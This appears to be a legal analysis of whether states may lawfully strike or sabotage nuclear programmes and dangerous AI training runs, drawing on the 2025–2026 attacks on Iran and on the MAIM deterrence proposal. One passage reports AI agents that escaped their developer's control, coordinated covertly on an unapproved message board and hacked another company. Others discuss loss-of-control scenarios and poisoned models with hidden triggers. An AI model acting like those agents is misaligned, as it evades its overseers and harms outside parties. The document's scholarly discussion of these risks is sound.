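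Lawyers, including some who had been sympathetic in 2025, found this case much weaker than the earlier one. Cohen and Shany pointed out that ceasefires had ended or sharply reduced the fighting on every front, and that the 2025 strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme, which removed much of the justification for attacking again. Schmitt and two colleagues had concluded shortly before the war that no justification like that of 2025 was available. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026), published on the day of the attack, called the attack a textbook violation of Article 2(4).

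Governments divided differently. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that his country "supports the United States in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". His Australian counterpart, Anthony Albanese, used almost the same words, and neither mentioned a legal basis.

Germany supported the operation's aims but declined to judge its legality. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that classifying the events under international law would have "relatively little effect", and that this was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister said that international law "isn't the only framework" for the situation. Belgium's foreign minister conceded that the operation "does not comply with the norms" but called it "justified for global security".

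Spain was the first EU member to oppose the war openly, and Italy later joined it in rejecting the war's legality. France also criticised its legality but blamed Iran for the wider escalation. The African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response, which included strikes on neighbouring states. China and Russia condemned the attack outright. In a joint statement with Iran in November, they referred to "acts of aggression" and said the attacks had violated the Charter's ban on force, according to *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV.

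Several things other than law help explain the mild reactions. Iran's government had killed many thousands of protesters in January, and its attacks on its neighbours lost it further sympathy. European states also depend on the United States for their defence, and Trump threatened Spain with sanctions over its legal stance.

### Whether the practice amounts to a new rule

These cases are far from establishing a new custom, and even further from establishing an exception to a rule that most lawyers consider peremptory. The attackers pleaded self-defence in 1981, 2025 and 2026, which confirms the existing rule under the International Court's 1986 reasoning. Israel offered no legal ground in 2007. Israel and the United States never asked other states to recognise a right to destroy a weapons programme as such, so other states have had no occasion to grant one. Iran and Iraq also bombed each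 other's reactor sites in the 1980s, but they were already at war, so those raids are weak evidence of a right to strike in peacetime.

The milder reactions cannot make up for this. Silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and after the strike on Al Kibar there was no claim to react to. In 2026 governments knew the attackers' claims, but a government that fears tariffs or the loss of American protection may keep quiet about an act it considers illegal. A government can also welcome a result without believing that the law allowed it, so sympathy is no better as evidence. According to Gill, expressions of "understanding" are not evidence of acceptance as law.

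Even some of the most supportive statements count against a new rule, because Macron and the Belgian foreign minister approved of the attacks while admitting that the law did not cover them. The Canadian and Australian statements are harder to discount, because they endorse the purpose that an exception would serve. If the two governments had claimed a right to use force for that purpose, and many others had done the same over several such cases, a custom might have begun to form. As they stand, the two statements express political support for an ally against one particular country.

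A good deal of practice also counts against an exception. Besides the condemnations of 1981, 2025 and 2026, the IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states sit, has twice resolved that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the principles of the Charter. Cohen and Shany warn against treating every condemnation as a considered legal view, since some of the states that condemned the 2026 war had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That is fair, but the same caution applies to expressions of support. If everything said for political reasons is set aside, too little remains on either side to support a new exception.

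Others worry more about the ban itself than about a new exception. A ban that no court can enforce depends on the consequences states face for breaking it, and those consequences have weakened. In 1981 the United States voted to condemn its ally Israel. In 2026 it was an attacker itself and could veto any similar resolution. A Just Security article noted that the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Australia and Canada had voted that same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's breach of Article 2(4). It warned that giving up on the article could harm them more in the long run than a quarrel with Washington. The lawyers who signed the 2025 petition on Völkerrechtsblog feared that each state would become "judge, jury and executioner" of threats it foresees.

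This worry is better founded than the claim that a new right has emerged. The German chancellor makes the existing rule easier to ignore when he says that legal classification makes little difference, though he does not propose a new one. However, the attackers still thought it worth arguing self-defence, and allies of the United States were not unanimous, since Spain and Italy were openly opposed. Reactions may also have been mild largely because of Iran's conduct, and might not be as mild for another target.

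Erosion of the ban would not produce the narrow exception some people want. An agreed exception could name the technology, set a standard of proof and limit how much force a state may use, but governments that merely tolerate strikes set no such conditions. In 2026, they responded mildly even to a war with much wider aims than stopping a nuclear programme.

### The effects on the programmes and on inspection

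The case for legally permitting such strikes also depends partly on whether they work. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition remains unknown. SIPRI reported in 2025 that American intelligence estimated the strikes had set Iran back by months, and that Grossi thought Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months". But in October 2026 Grossi saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities hit in either year, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. Much less is known about what Iran may be doing elsewhere, because inspection has largely collapsed.

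Before the attacks, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily and had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Their access was already incomplete, because Iran had stopped applying an additional agreement on wider inspections in February 2021. Since then, the IAEA had been unable to visit the workshops that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. But the inspectors knew where the most dangerous material was. After the first Israeli strikes, according to SIPRI, Iran broke the IAEA's seals and moved the containers.

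Inspection then broke down in stages, most of which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) sets out:

- **June 2025:** the IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, for their safety.
- **2 July 2025:** Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.
- **9 September 2025:** Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections. By November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared, as Grossi told the Board in a statement by the IAEA (2025).
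- **20 November 2025:** the Board demanded information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.
- **28 February 2026:** the new war stopped inspections again. Since then inspectors have visited only the nuclear power station at Bushehr.
- **September 2026:** the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for breaching its nuclear obligations, which it had last done twenty years earlier, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

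The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it could not establish the location of the 440.9 kilograms or of another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, so it could not conclude that Iran had kept its nuclear material out of weapons work. It knew least about Isfahan, where Iran declared a new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. Seventeen months later the inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, and the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

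Iran blames the attackers for the lack of inspections. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Ambassador Najafi (2026) told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". He invoked two rules of treaty law that can release a state from an obligation if performance has become impossible or circumstances have changed fundamentally. He also insisted that Iran had not suspended its obligations, which is difficult to reconcile with the law of July 2025. The IAEA holds that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

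Iran's argument is strongest for bombed tunnels in wartime, since the IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the danger. It is weak for the 13 declared facilities that the 2025 attacks did not hit, some of which inspectors visited that autumn without reported harm. The attacks interrupted inspections, and Iran's decisions have since kept much of that work from resuming.

A decision to use force against a dangerous technology depends on knowing how far the programme has advanced, and the first strike on Iran destroyed much of that knowledge. This is a problem for anyone who would permit such force. When Israel claimed in 2026 that Iran was rebuilding in places Israel could not hit, inspectors had no way to verify the claim. SIPRI had warned in 2025 that such uncertainty raised the risk of further attacks.

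Other states may also become warier of inspection. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that American and Israeli attacks have twice followed critical IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses both countries of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military action. A state has less reason to answer inspectors openly if it thinks its answers will help someone choose targets.

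The attacks were meant to disarm Iran, but they may strengthen the case there for building a bomb. According to SIPRI, North Korea left the NPT in 2003 believing that without nuclear weapons it might share Iraq's fate. The treaty lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and an attack on its territory could qualify. The Russian news site The Insider (2026) reported that on 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the leadership to consider leaving the treaty and to revise its defence doctrine.

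## Whether an unsafe training run can count as an armed attack

Israel could at least point to missiles that Iran had already fired at it. A state that wants to stop a training run abroad will usually have no such earlier attack to cite, so to rely on self-defence it has to argue that the training is itself an armed attack or will very soon lead to one.

### The case for treating a bid for superintelligence as an attack

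Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang come close to this argument in their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence rather than wait, because the result could threaten the state's survival whether or not the rival keeps control of the AI. The sabotage could range from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. If the major powers all know this, none should dare to try for superintelligence alone. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate, but under MAIM the sabotage comes before any attack.

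Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, go further and write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They point to the military lead that superintelligence would bring, and stress that rivals could not rely on its owner's promises. An American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia, for example.

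The most likely route to such a lead is what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can overcome. It would also make a loss of control more likely, since humans would supervise little of the work. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that other states would see an imminent threat to their existence and could justly call sabotage self-defence.

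Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), analysts at the American research institute RAND, took the opposite view in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, and that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act.

Threatening to bomb a rival's data centre and becoming more powerful than a rival may well both be coercive, but the law treats them very differently. A government that announces it will bomb the data centre breaches Article 2(4) by the announcement alone, unless the bombing would be lawful. No rule forbids a state to become powerful. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. The Charter also requires an armed attack, not an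 "act of war", before a state may use force in self-defence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as national security officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about official opinion, but changing the law would need the agreement of nearly all states. They also compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent is awkward because most governments that discussed the legality of the 2025 strikes condemned them.

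### A company in State A

Suppose a private company in State A is six months from starting a training run, and State B believes the resulting model will be able to do AI research without human help. The company will use one very large data centre, where it also rents computing power to banks and hospitals. A's government knows about the plan and has neither ordered nor forbidden it. A has not threatened B. B is considering a missile strike on the data centre.

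B might fear a loss of control, in which the model, or a successor it builds, escapes its makers and harms people everywhere. Or B might fear dominance, in which the company keeps control of the model, A's government takes over the technology, and B ends up at A's mercy. In either case, B must identify an armed attack and who is responsible for it, and show that the attack is imminent and that a strike would be necessary and proportionate.

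### What B would have to call an attack

The International Court distinguishes an armed attack from lesser force by its scale and effects. Buchan argues that even lesser force requires harm to people, property or infrastructure in another state. On his view, a state that sends troops over a border doesn't use force if they harm nothing once they are there, though some lawyers disagree. He also finds that states do not treat planting attack software in a foreign network as force. A training run intrudes on other states much less than either of these. Until somebody uses the model, the run's direct effects are heavy electricity use and changed model weights on machines in A.

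In an article in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026), Katie Johnston argues that AI makes little difference to the armed-attack threshold. The gravity of an attack depends on the harm, whether a general or a machine decided to launch it. If A's AI system crashed B's aircraft, the attack would be as grave as if A's air force had shot them down. But a system's intelligence does not itself count towards gravity, because a very capable model that has harmed nobody has had no effects to measure.

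B might instead call the run an unlawful threat of force. Buchan thinks that sending a military AI system into another state may amount to one. But a threat requires an intention to use force against the target, and A has expressed none. Even a real threat would not be an armed attack, so it would not by itself entitle B to use force.

Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is more persuasive about timing than about what counts as an attack. If A could disarm B as soon as A had superintelligence, a rule that made B wait until A attacked would leave B with no defence. That is a reason to let B act early against an attack that A is going to make, but it does not make the growth of A's power an attack.

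### Whether an accident can be an attack

If the company loses control of its AI, nobody in A will have meant to harm B. Most writers on the subject hold that a state breaches the ban on force only if it intends to use force. Buchan distinguishes three versions of this requirement:

- **Specific intent:** the state hits the target it was aiming at.
- **Hostile intent:** the state means to use force against the country it hits, even if it strikes the wrong building there.
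- **General intent:** the state means to use force against someone, even if it hits a different country by mistake.

A loss of control would satisfy none of them. But Buchan thinks all three are mistaken, because they would leave victims unprotected against faulty AI. He cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which the United States blamed on an outdated map. China called the bombing a blatant breach of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not". He also cites recent statements on cyber operations by Australia and New Zealand, which cover effects that are "intended or reasonably expected".

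This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. China did not expressly invoke the ban on force, and the two statements concern operations that a state has deliberately launched. The International Court has also given some weight to intention. When the United States claimed in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003) that Iran had attacked its shipping, the Court noted a lack of proof that Iran had laid mines specifically to harm American vessels.

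Buchan would instead use causation to limit a state's responsibility. A state would be responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in its position could have foreseen. He prefers foreseeability to a requirement that the harm be direct, which would exclude most knock-on effects, and to the American standard of proximate results, which he finds too vague. On his view, a state that deploys an AI system without reasonable confidence in how it will behave should be responsible for any force the system uses, including attacks that nobody programmed, but a state that had tested the system thoroughly would not be responsible for a freak failure.

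If A's government were doing the training itself, this reasoning would help B to hold it responsible after a disaster. A could hardly call a loss of control unforeseeable if B, and perhaps A's own researchers, had warned of it for months. But B may strike before the disaster only if an attack is imminent. A leak from a badly run chemical plant can be foreseeable for years without being imminent on any particular day. A could therefore be responsible for a catastrophe that B had no right to prevent by force.

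### Who is responsible when a company's AI does harm

Attribution, which connects conduct to a state, is separate from causation. The conduct of soldiers, intelligence officers and other state organs counts as the state's even when they exceed their instructions. A private company's conduct counts as the state's only in special cases, for instance if the government directs or controls it, or later adopts it as its own. Since A's government has merely let the company proceed, the run is not an act of A.

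The problem is less severe if B fears dominance. A's government would have to take control of the model before using it to dominate anyone, and whatever it then did with the model would be its own act. But six months before the run, only the company is involved. If B fears a loss of control instead, A's government might never become involved.

An incident in July 2026 showed that AI can harm outsiders without any state behind it. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps without constant instructions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

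*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI's agents used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not approved, to coordinate a hack lasting several days. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). For its investigation, METR sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days.

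No government ordered this attack, and breaking into a company's computers is well short of an armed attack. But suppose agents like these had broken into the controls of B's power grid and caused a blackout that killed people. B would have suffered harm on the scale of an armed attack, though no state or person had decided to inflict it.

The break-in also matters for foreseeability. Buchan suggests that the next generation of technology might include an AI system that uses force its developer never authorised. The OpenAI agents did not use force in the legal sense, but they acted far outside what their developer had permitted. Buchan would hold a state responsible for a drone crash if a similar drone had already crashed for the same reason. By that logic, the next escape will be harder to excuse as unforeseeable.

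If B cannot hold A responsible, B might claim a right to strike the company itself. Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a group based in another country may use force there without that country's consent if the government there will not or cannot deal with the threat. *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (Terranova, 2023) notes that the doctrine is controversial. Even supporters of the doctrine could not easily apply it here, because the company has not attacked anyone. B would also have to find out whether A's government was willing to stop the run, and that government would have strong reason to stop it if it came to believe the run might kill its own citizens.

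In any case, the doctrine would limit B's use of force. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defence*, explains that a state responding to an attack by a private group may target only that group. It may not target the host country's infrastructure, even its military infrastructure, unless the group also uses it. B could strike the data centre but not A's air defences, which it might have to disable to reach the data centre.

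### How close the attack would have to be

Roscini sets a strict standard for imminence. He argues that if states may use force before an attack at all, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything else.

In the example, five things still have to happen for B to be attacked. The company must complete the run. The model must be able to do AI research alone. That research must lead to superintelligence. The superintelligence must escape control or pass into the hands of A's government. Finally, the superintelligence or the government must attack B. Even if B thinks each step is 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That risk would rightly alarm any government, but it does not make an attack unavoidable.

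Schmitt's last-window test is more favourable to early action, but it still requires an enemy that is able to attack and has committed itself to doing so. If B fears a loss of control, nobody has made that commitment, and the AI that might do the harm does not yet exist. If B's lawyers dropped the requirement and looked only at how likely the disaster is, they would have a test for dangerous activities rather than attacks, and it would also cover reactors and virus laboratories.

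In the case where B fears dominance, A might at least form an intention to attack, but it has made no threats from which Schmitt could infer a commitment to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja instead argue that B may regard A's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat because B can't be sure that A wouldn't use it against B. This distrust explains B's fear, but as a legal test it would let almost any state strike a stronger rival that was about to pull further ahead.

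This may also not be B's last chance to act. The policy analyst David Abecassis has argued that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. If they are right, B cannot claim that its last opportunity comes six months before the run starts. They also set their own red line later, considering disruption clearly warranted once a huge fleet of AI systems is building the next generation without human help.

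If Abecassis is right, B might have to act before that point, but would have little evidence to go on. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that states will find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. AI already does part of this research, so there may be no obvious date when the research becomes fully automated.

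Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. They note that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and that nobody has tried to find out. They would also use inspections to make the lines clearer over time. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as deterrence, because a rival may hold back for fear of what might happen. But a state that claims self-defence needs evidence of a particular attack, which a vague red line does not provide.

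Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, doubts that a last window will ever appear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance lets one country disarm the others. He worries more about smaller dangers, including incidents in which AI models cause harm of their own accord, and the Hugging Face break-in looks like one such incident. His forecast could be wrong, particularly if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. But B would need good evidence that it was wrong about this company's run, and such evidence would be hard to get before the run began.

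### What B could do instead

A state may not use force in self-defence if something else would protect it. According to Roscini, it does not have to try every alternative first, such as negotiation, economic sanctions or law enforcement, but it must have reasonable grounds to expect that the alternatives would fail.

If B fears a loss of control, its best alternative to force is to persuade A, because A is in the same danger. A's government can stop the company with a court order. A may suspect that B is exaggerating the risk to slow down a competitor. B could respond by sharing its evidence or by offering to halt similar work at home under inspection. B could plausibly say that talking was useless only if A refused every serious offer.

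If B fears dominance, A's government has less reason to listen, because it may want exactly what B is afraid of. B could still negotiate limits that apply to both countries, restrict exports that the company needs, or try to keep up in AI research. It could also make itself harder to defeat:

- Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit themselves not to attack each other's AI projects, while protecting their infrastructure and preserving their ability to retaliate.
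- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and would make the AI ecosystem more resilient. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.)

These measures count as legal alternatives only if they would protect B from the attack as well as a strike would. Hidden missiles and hardened networks might protect B against A's government, which has its own cities to lose, but they would do much less against an AI that nobody controls and that has no reason to fear retaliation. Resilience is therefore a better answer if B fears dominance, while persuading A is better if B fears an accident.

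B must also have reason to think the strike would work. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. B might destroy one data centre and find the company training in another a few months later. If the danger is an accident, a company in a third country could have the same accident.

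Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. It could slow the rival down, make it spend money on protection and, through early sabotage, signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. But a strike meant as a signal is not self-defence. Roberto Ago, who studied the question for the International Law Commission, wrote that the purpose must be to repel the attack and "nothing else". A strike that only delayed the run might still qualify if the delay gave B time to protect itself in some other way, but B would have to explain how.

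### Proportionality and the strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Some lawyers judge proportionality by comparing the harm done in self-defence with the harm done by the attack. The International Court did something like this in *Oil Platforms*, when it found that the United States had acted disproportionately by destroying two Iranian frigates and other craft after a mine damaged, but did not sink, one American warship. Nobody in B has been hurt, so B has no such harm to compare.

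Most scholars, including Roscini, compare the force used with what is needed to stop the attack. This test suits an attack that has not happened yet, but it hardly restrains a government that expects its whole population to be killed or subjugated, since almost any destruction would seem small by comparison. The limits on B must therefore come mainly from the requirement of an imminent attack and the rules on what B may target.

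If B fired missiles at A, it would start an armed conflict, and the law of armed conflict would apply however good B's reasons were. Under that law, B may attack only military objectives, meaning objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. Roscini notes that the law of self-defence might occasionally allow a strike on a civilian object if nothing else would stop an attack, but that the law of armed conflict would still forbid it.

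On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that the strikes caused fires and power cuts, and that firefighting did further damage. A third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, apparently by a drone that landed nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the attacks as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

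The strikes cut people in the Emirates off from banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon urged customers to back up their data in other regions. The centres there were still not working normally on 11 March. Nobody has shown publicly that any military was using them. Iranian state television said the purpose of the strikes was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, but Just Security points out that an attacker has to establish that role before it strikes.

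A data centre that runs military AI or stores intelligence can be a lawful target. Its expected future use can also make it one, but speculation about that use isn't enough. If B fears A's dominance, it would struggle to show that the data centre is a lawful target, because the company does no military work today and B is only predicting that A's government will take over the model. B's case is even weaker if it fears a loss of control. A data centre does not contribute to A's military action just because it might cause a disaster, so it remains a civilian object, and B could not lawfully bomb it even with proof that a catastrophe was imminent.

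If the data centre did serve A's military, B would have to consider the banks and hospitals that depend on it. The United States and Israel hold that a building used for both military and civilian purposes is a military objective as a whole, so an attacker need not weigh damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose view is also widely accepted, would count that damage and require the attacker to use a less destructive method where possible, such as a cyber operation. Even under the US and Israeli view, an attacker must weigh deaths, injuries and damage outside the building, including at a hospital that loses its systems.

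The harm in some cases may be less than it was in the Gulf. Amazon's centres there served many ordinary customers, whereas a site that only trained AI would support fewer civilian services. But UNIDIR observes that the same data centres often carry both military and civilian work, and an outsider may not be able to tell what else a particular site is doing.

### Facts that would give B a better case

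B would have a much stronger claim of self-defence against A's government if A took over the company, put the finished model in charge of a new missile force, and threatened to attack on a fixed date unless B gave up a province. B would know who was going to attack, with what, and roughly when. Lawyers who accept self-defence against imminent attacks would allow B to strike as A prepared to launch. But B would be defending itself against the missiles and the people who had decided to fire them rather than against the training run, which would already be over.

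The situation would be different if an escaped AI were already shutting down B's hospitals and power stations from machines in A, and A could not stop it. The harm would be as grave as an armed attack and would still be going on, so B would no longer have to predict anything. B could claim a right to disable those machines, but it would have to rely on Johnston's view that an attack requires no intention, and probably also on the disputed "unwilling or unable" doctrine. By then, however, the AI might have copied itself to machines in a dozen other countries.

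## Disabling without force, and the plea of necessity

If State B fears an AI model that a company in State A is about to train, it would have great trouble justifying a missile strike as self-defence. Hacking the company to spoil the training run might be easier to justify. If the hack does not count as force, Article 2(4) does not forbid it, and B needs no exception to that ban. Other rules still protect A, however, so B must comply with them or have a legal excuse for breaking them.

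### When a cyber operation counts as force

Governments and lawyers mostly answer this with the scale-and-effects test. A cyber operation is a use of force if the amount of harm it does (scale) and the kind of harm (effects) are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as force. The test comes from the *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study by an international group of experts hosted by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. The experts took the phrase from the International Court's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, where the Court used it to identify armed attacks. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) found no government that objects to the test and a growing number that have adopted it. The 55 members of the African Union adopted it in 2024.

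Cyber operations that injure people or do extensive damage are the clear cases of a use of force. Poland's example is permanent damage to a power plant, and Israel's is hackers causing a train collision. The United States asks whether the hack does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would.

Operations that break nothing are harder to classify. The Tallinn experts listed factors that governments would probably weigh, including how severe the harm is, how quickly and directly it follows, how deeply the hackers intrude, and whether the operation is military in character. They thought only severity could settle the matter by itself. On this approach, a brief outage that merely annoys people is unlikely to be force, however deeply the hackers got in, but a hack that crippled a national economy might be. The Netherlands and Denmark do not rule out that very serious economic harm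 could be enough. Norway states more firmly that sabotaging a country's banking system may amount to force. Schmitt and Pakkam caution that governments pick different factors from the list and add their own.

Corrupting the training data or freezing the software would very probably fall below the threshold, because a spoiled training run could cost one company a lot of money but would do far less harm than the collapse of a banking system. Destroying the chips is different, and the nearest precedent is Stuxnet.

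Stuxnet was a malicious program, discovered in 2010, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it. By the American standard it looks like force, since a bomb could have broken the same machines. One reason to doubt this is that it hurt nobody and damaged only part of one plant. Iran's own standard, published in 2020, refers to material damage that is "widespread and grave", though it stresses the protection of vital infrastructure.

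Many lawyers call Stuxnet a use of force, but no state had done so when two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, reviewed the question in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024). This silence is only weak evidence that governments think such sabotage is lawful because, as with Al Kibar, other governments had no legal claim to respond to. If B used malware to burn out the company's chips, it would probably be using force, even if no government said so publicly.

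### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging a rival's AI

The Lieber Institute article summarises a longer chapter by Corn and Jensen (2023), in *“Attacking” Big Data*, on whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development. They start from China's advantage in collecting data. An opponent can damage an AI system by corrupting its training data, a technique called data poisoning.

Corn and Jensen first rule out self-defence, because they consider China's AI development "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, or even to a use of force. In most cases it is not unlawful intervention in American affairs either, so the United States could not respond with countermeasures. But the United States would not need to justify its own operation as self-defence or a countermeasure if that operation broke no rule. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is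 unlikely to count as force, and they know of no rule that makes either cyber sabotage or espionage unlawful in itself. They conclude that carefully designed operations could impede Chinese AI without breaching international law, though they say they are not recommending this.

Corn and Jensen also recall that states have long practised sabotage in peacetime. German agents blew up a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916, before the United States entered the First World War. In the early 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union acquire doctored software that, by their account, led to a major pipeline disaster. Both examples involve physical destruction, which would count as force today, so they offer little support for the milder operations that Corn and Jensen have in mind. Nor do they show that states consider such sabotage lawful.

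The main limit Corn and Jensen accept is the rule of non-intervention. An operation breaches it if it is coercive and concerns matters that the target state is entitled to decide for itself. Whether a government or a company owns the data may affect whether the operation concerns such matters, but it has little bearing on coercion. Coercion depends on the result the saboteur intends. If the United States corrupted data to dictate China's actions, or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be coercive. Corn and Jensen would judge each case separately, and they note that there is very little state practice to rely on.

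This limit is a bigger problem for B than for a government that only wants to slow a competitor. If B secretly degrades the data, A can still choose its own AI policy and just gets worse results. But if B wants A to give up superintelligence, and lets A know why its training runs keep failing, B is trying to control that choice. MAIM depends on the rival knowing about the threat, so the better an operation works as deterrence, the harder it is to keep outside the rule of non-intervention.

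### The objection from sovereignty

Many governments think that hacking a foreign network can be unlawful without any coercion, because it violates the other state's sovereignty over its territory. The Japanese international lawyer Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides governments into three camps:

- France and the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems in another is a violation, whatever its effects.
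- Most Western and like-minded governments, among them Japan, follow the second edition of the *Tallinn Manual* (2017). They require physical damage, a loss of functionality, or interference with inherently governmental functions.
- The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace and relies on non-intervention instead. The United States has avoided taking a clear position.

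An operation that visibly halted the training run would cause a loss of functionality, so both the first and second camps would consider it a breach of A's sovereignty. Data poisoning is harder to classify. Kurosaki notes that one could call a poisoned model impaired from the start, but it might be impossible to prove this for months or years. Corn and Jensen's conclusion is therefore safest under the British view and fails completely under the French and African one.

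Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest position. The United States and the United Kingdom now describe AI models and computing sites as strategic assets, and they have an interest in a rule that protects them from foreign hackers. But both also want to keep hacking other countries. Their interests may change before their legal positions do, and a custom is hard to establish while two of the most capable cyber powers do not accept it.

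Data poisoning also has a practical drawback if B fears that the company will lose control of its model. Kurosaki cites research showing that a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and that standard safety training may fail to remove the hidden behaviour. Planting such faults in a model that is already hard to control could make the danger worse, so B would do better to stop the run openly.

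### Countermeasures and the need for a prior breach

B could admit that its hack violated A's sovereignty and defend it as a countermeasure, a breach one state commits to make another stop its own breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. B must direct the measure at the state that broke the law, keep it proportionate and avoid force. Except in urgent cases, it must first call on A to comply and offer to negotiate. The effects should be reversible as far as possible, so locking the company out of its training software for a month would be easier to defend than wiping the model's weights.

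The main obstacle to countermeasures is that A must already have broken an obligation it owes to B, and no general rule forbids training an AI model. B also acts at its own risk, because if A turns out to have broken no rule, B alone is in the wrong, even if it acted in good faith.

### Whether A breaches its duty to prevent harm

The most plausible breach would be of a state's duty to take care that activities on its territory, including those of private companies, do not cause significant harm abroad. The duty developed mainly through disputes about pollution, and the International Court explained it at length in a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

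States must use all the means reasonably available to them, according to an analysis from the University of Auckland, and the Court called the standard for climate change "stringent". A state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" of serious or irreversible harm, according to an article on Völkerrechtsblog. But the Court also made clear, as Verfassungsblog reports, that due diligence is only a standard for judging how a state carries out some other obligation. B therefore has to show that a duty to prevent harm covers AI, not just accuse A of carelessness.

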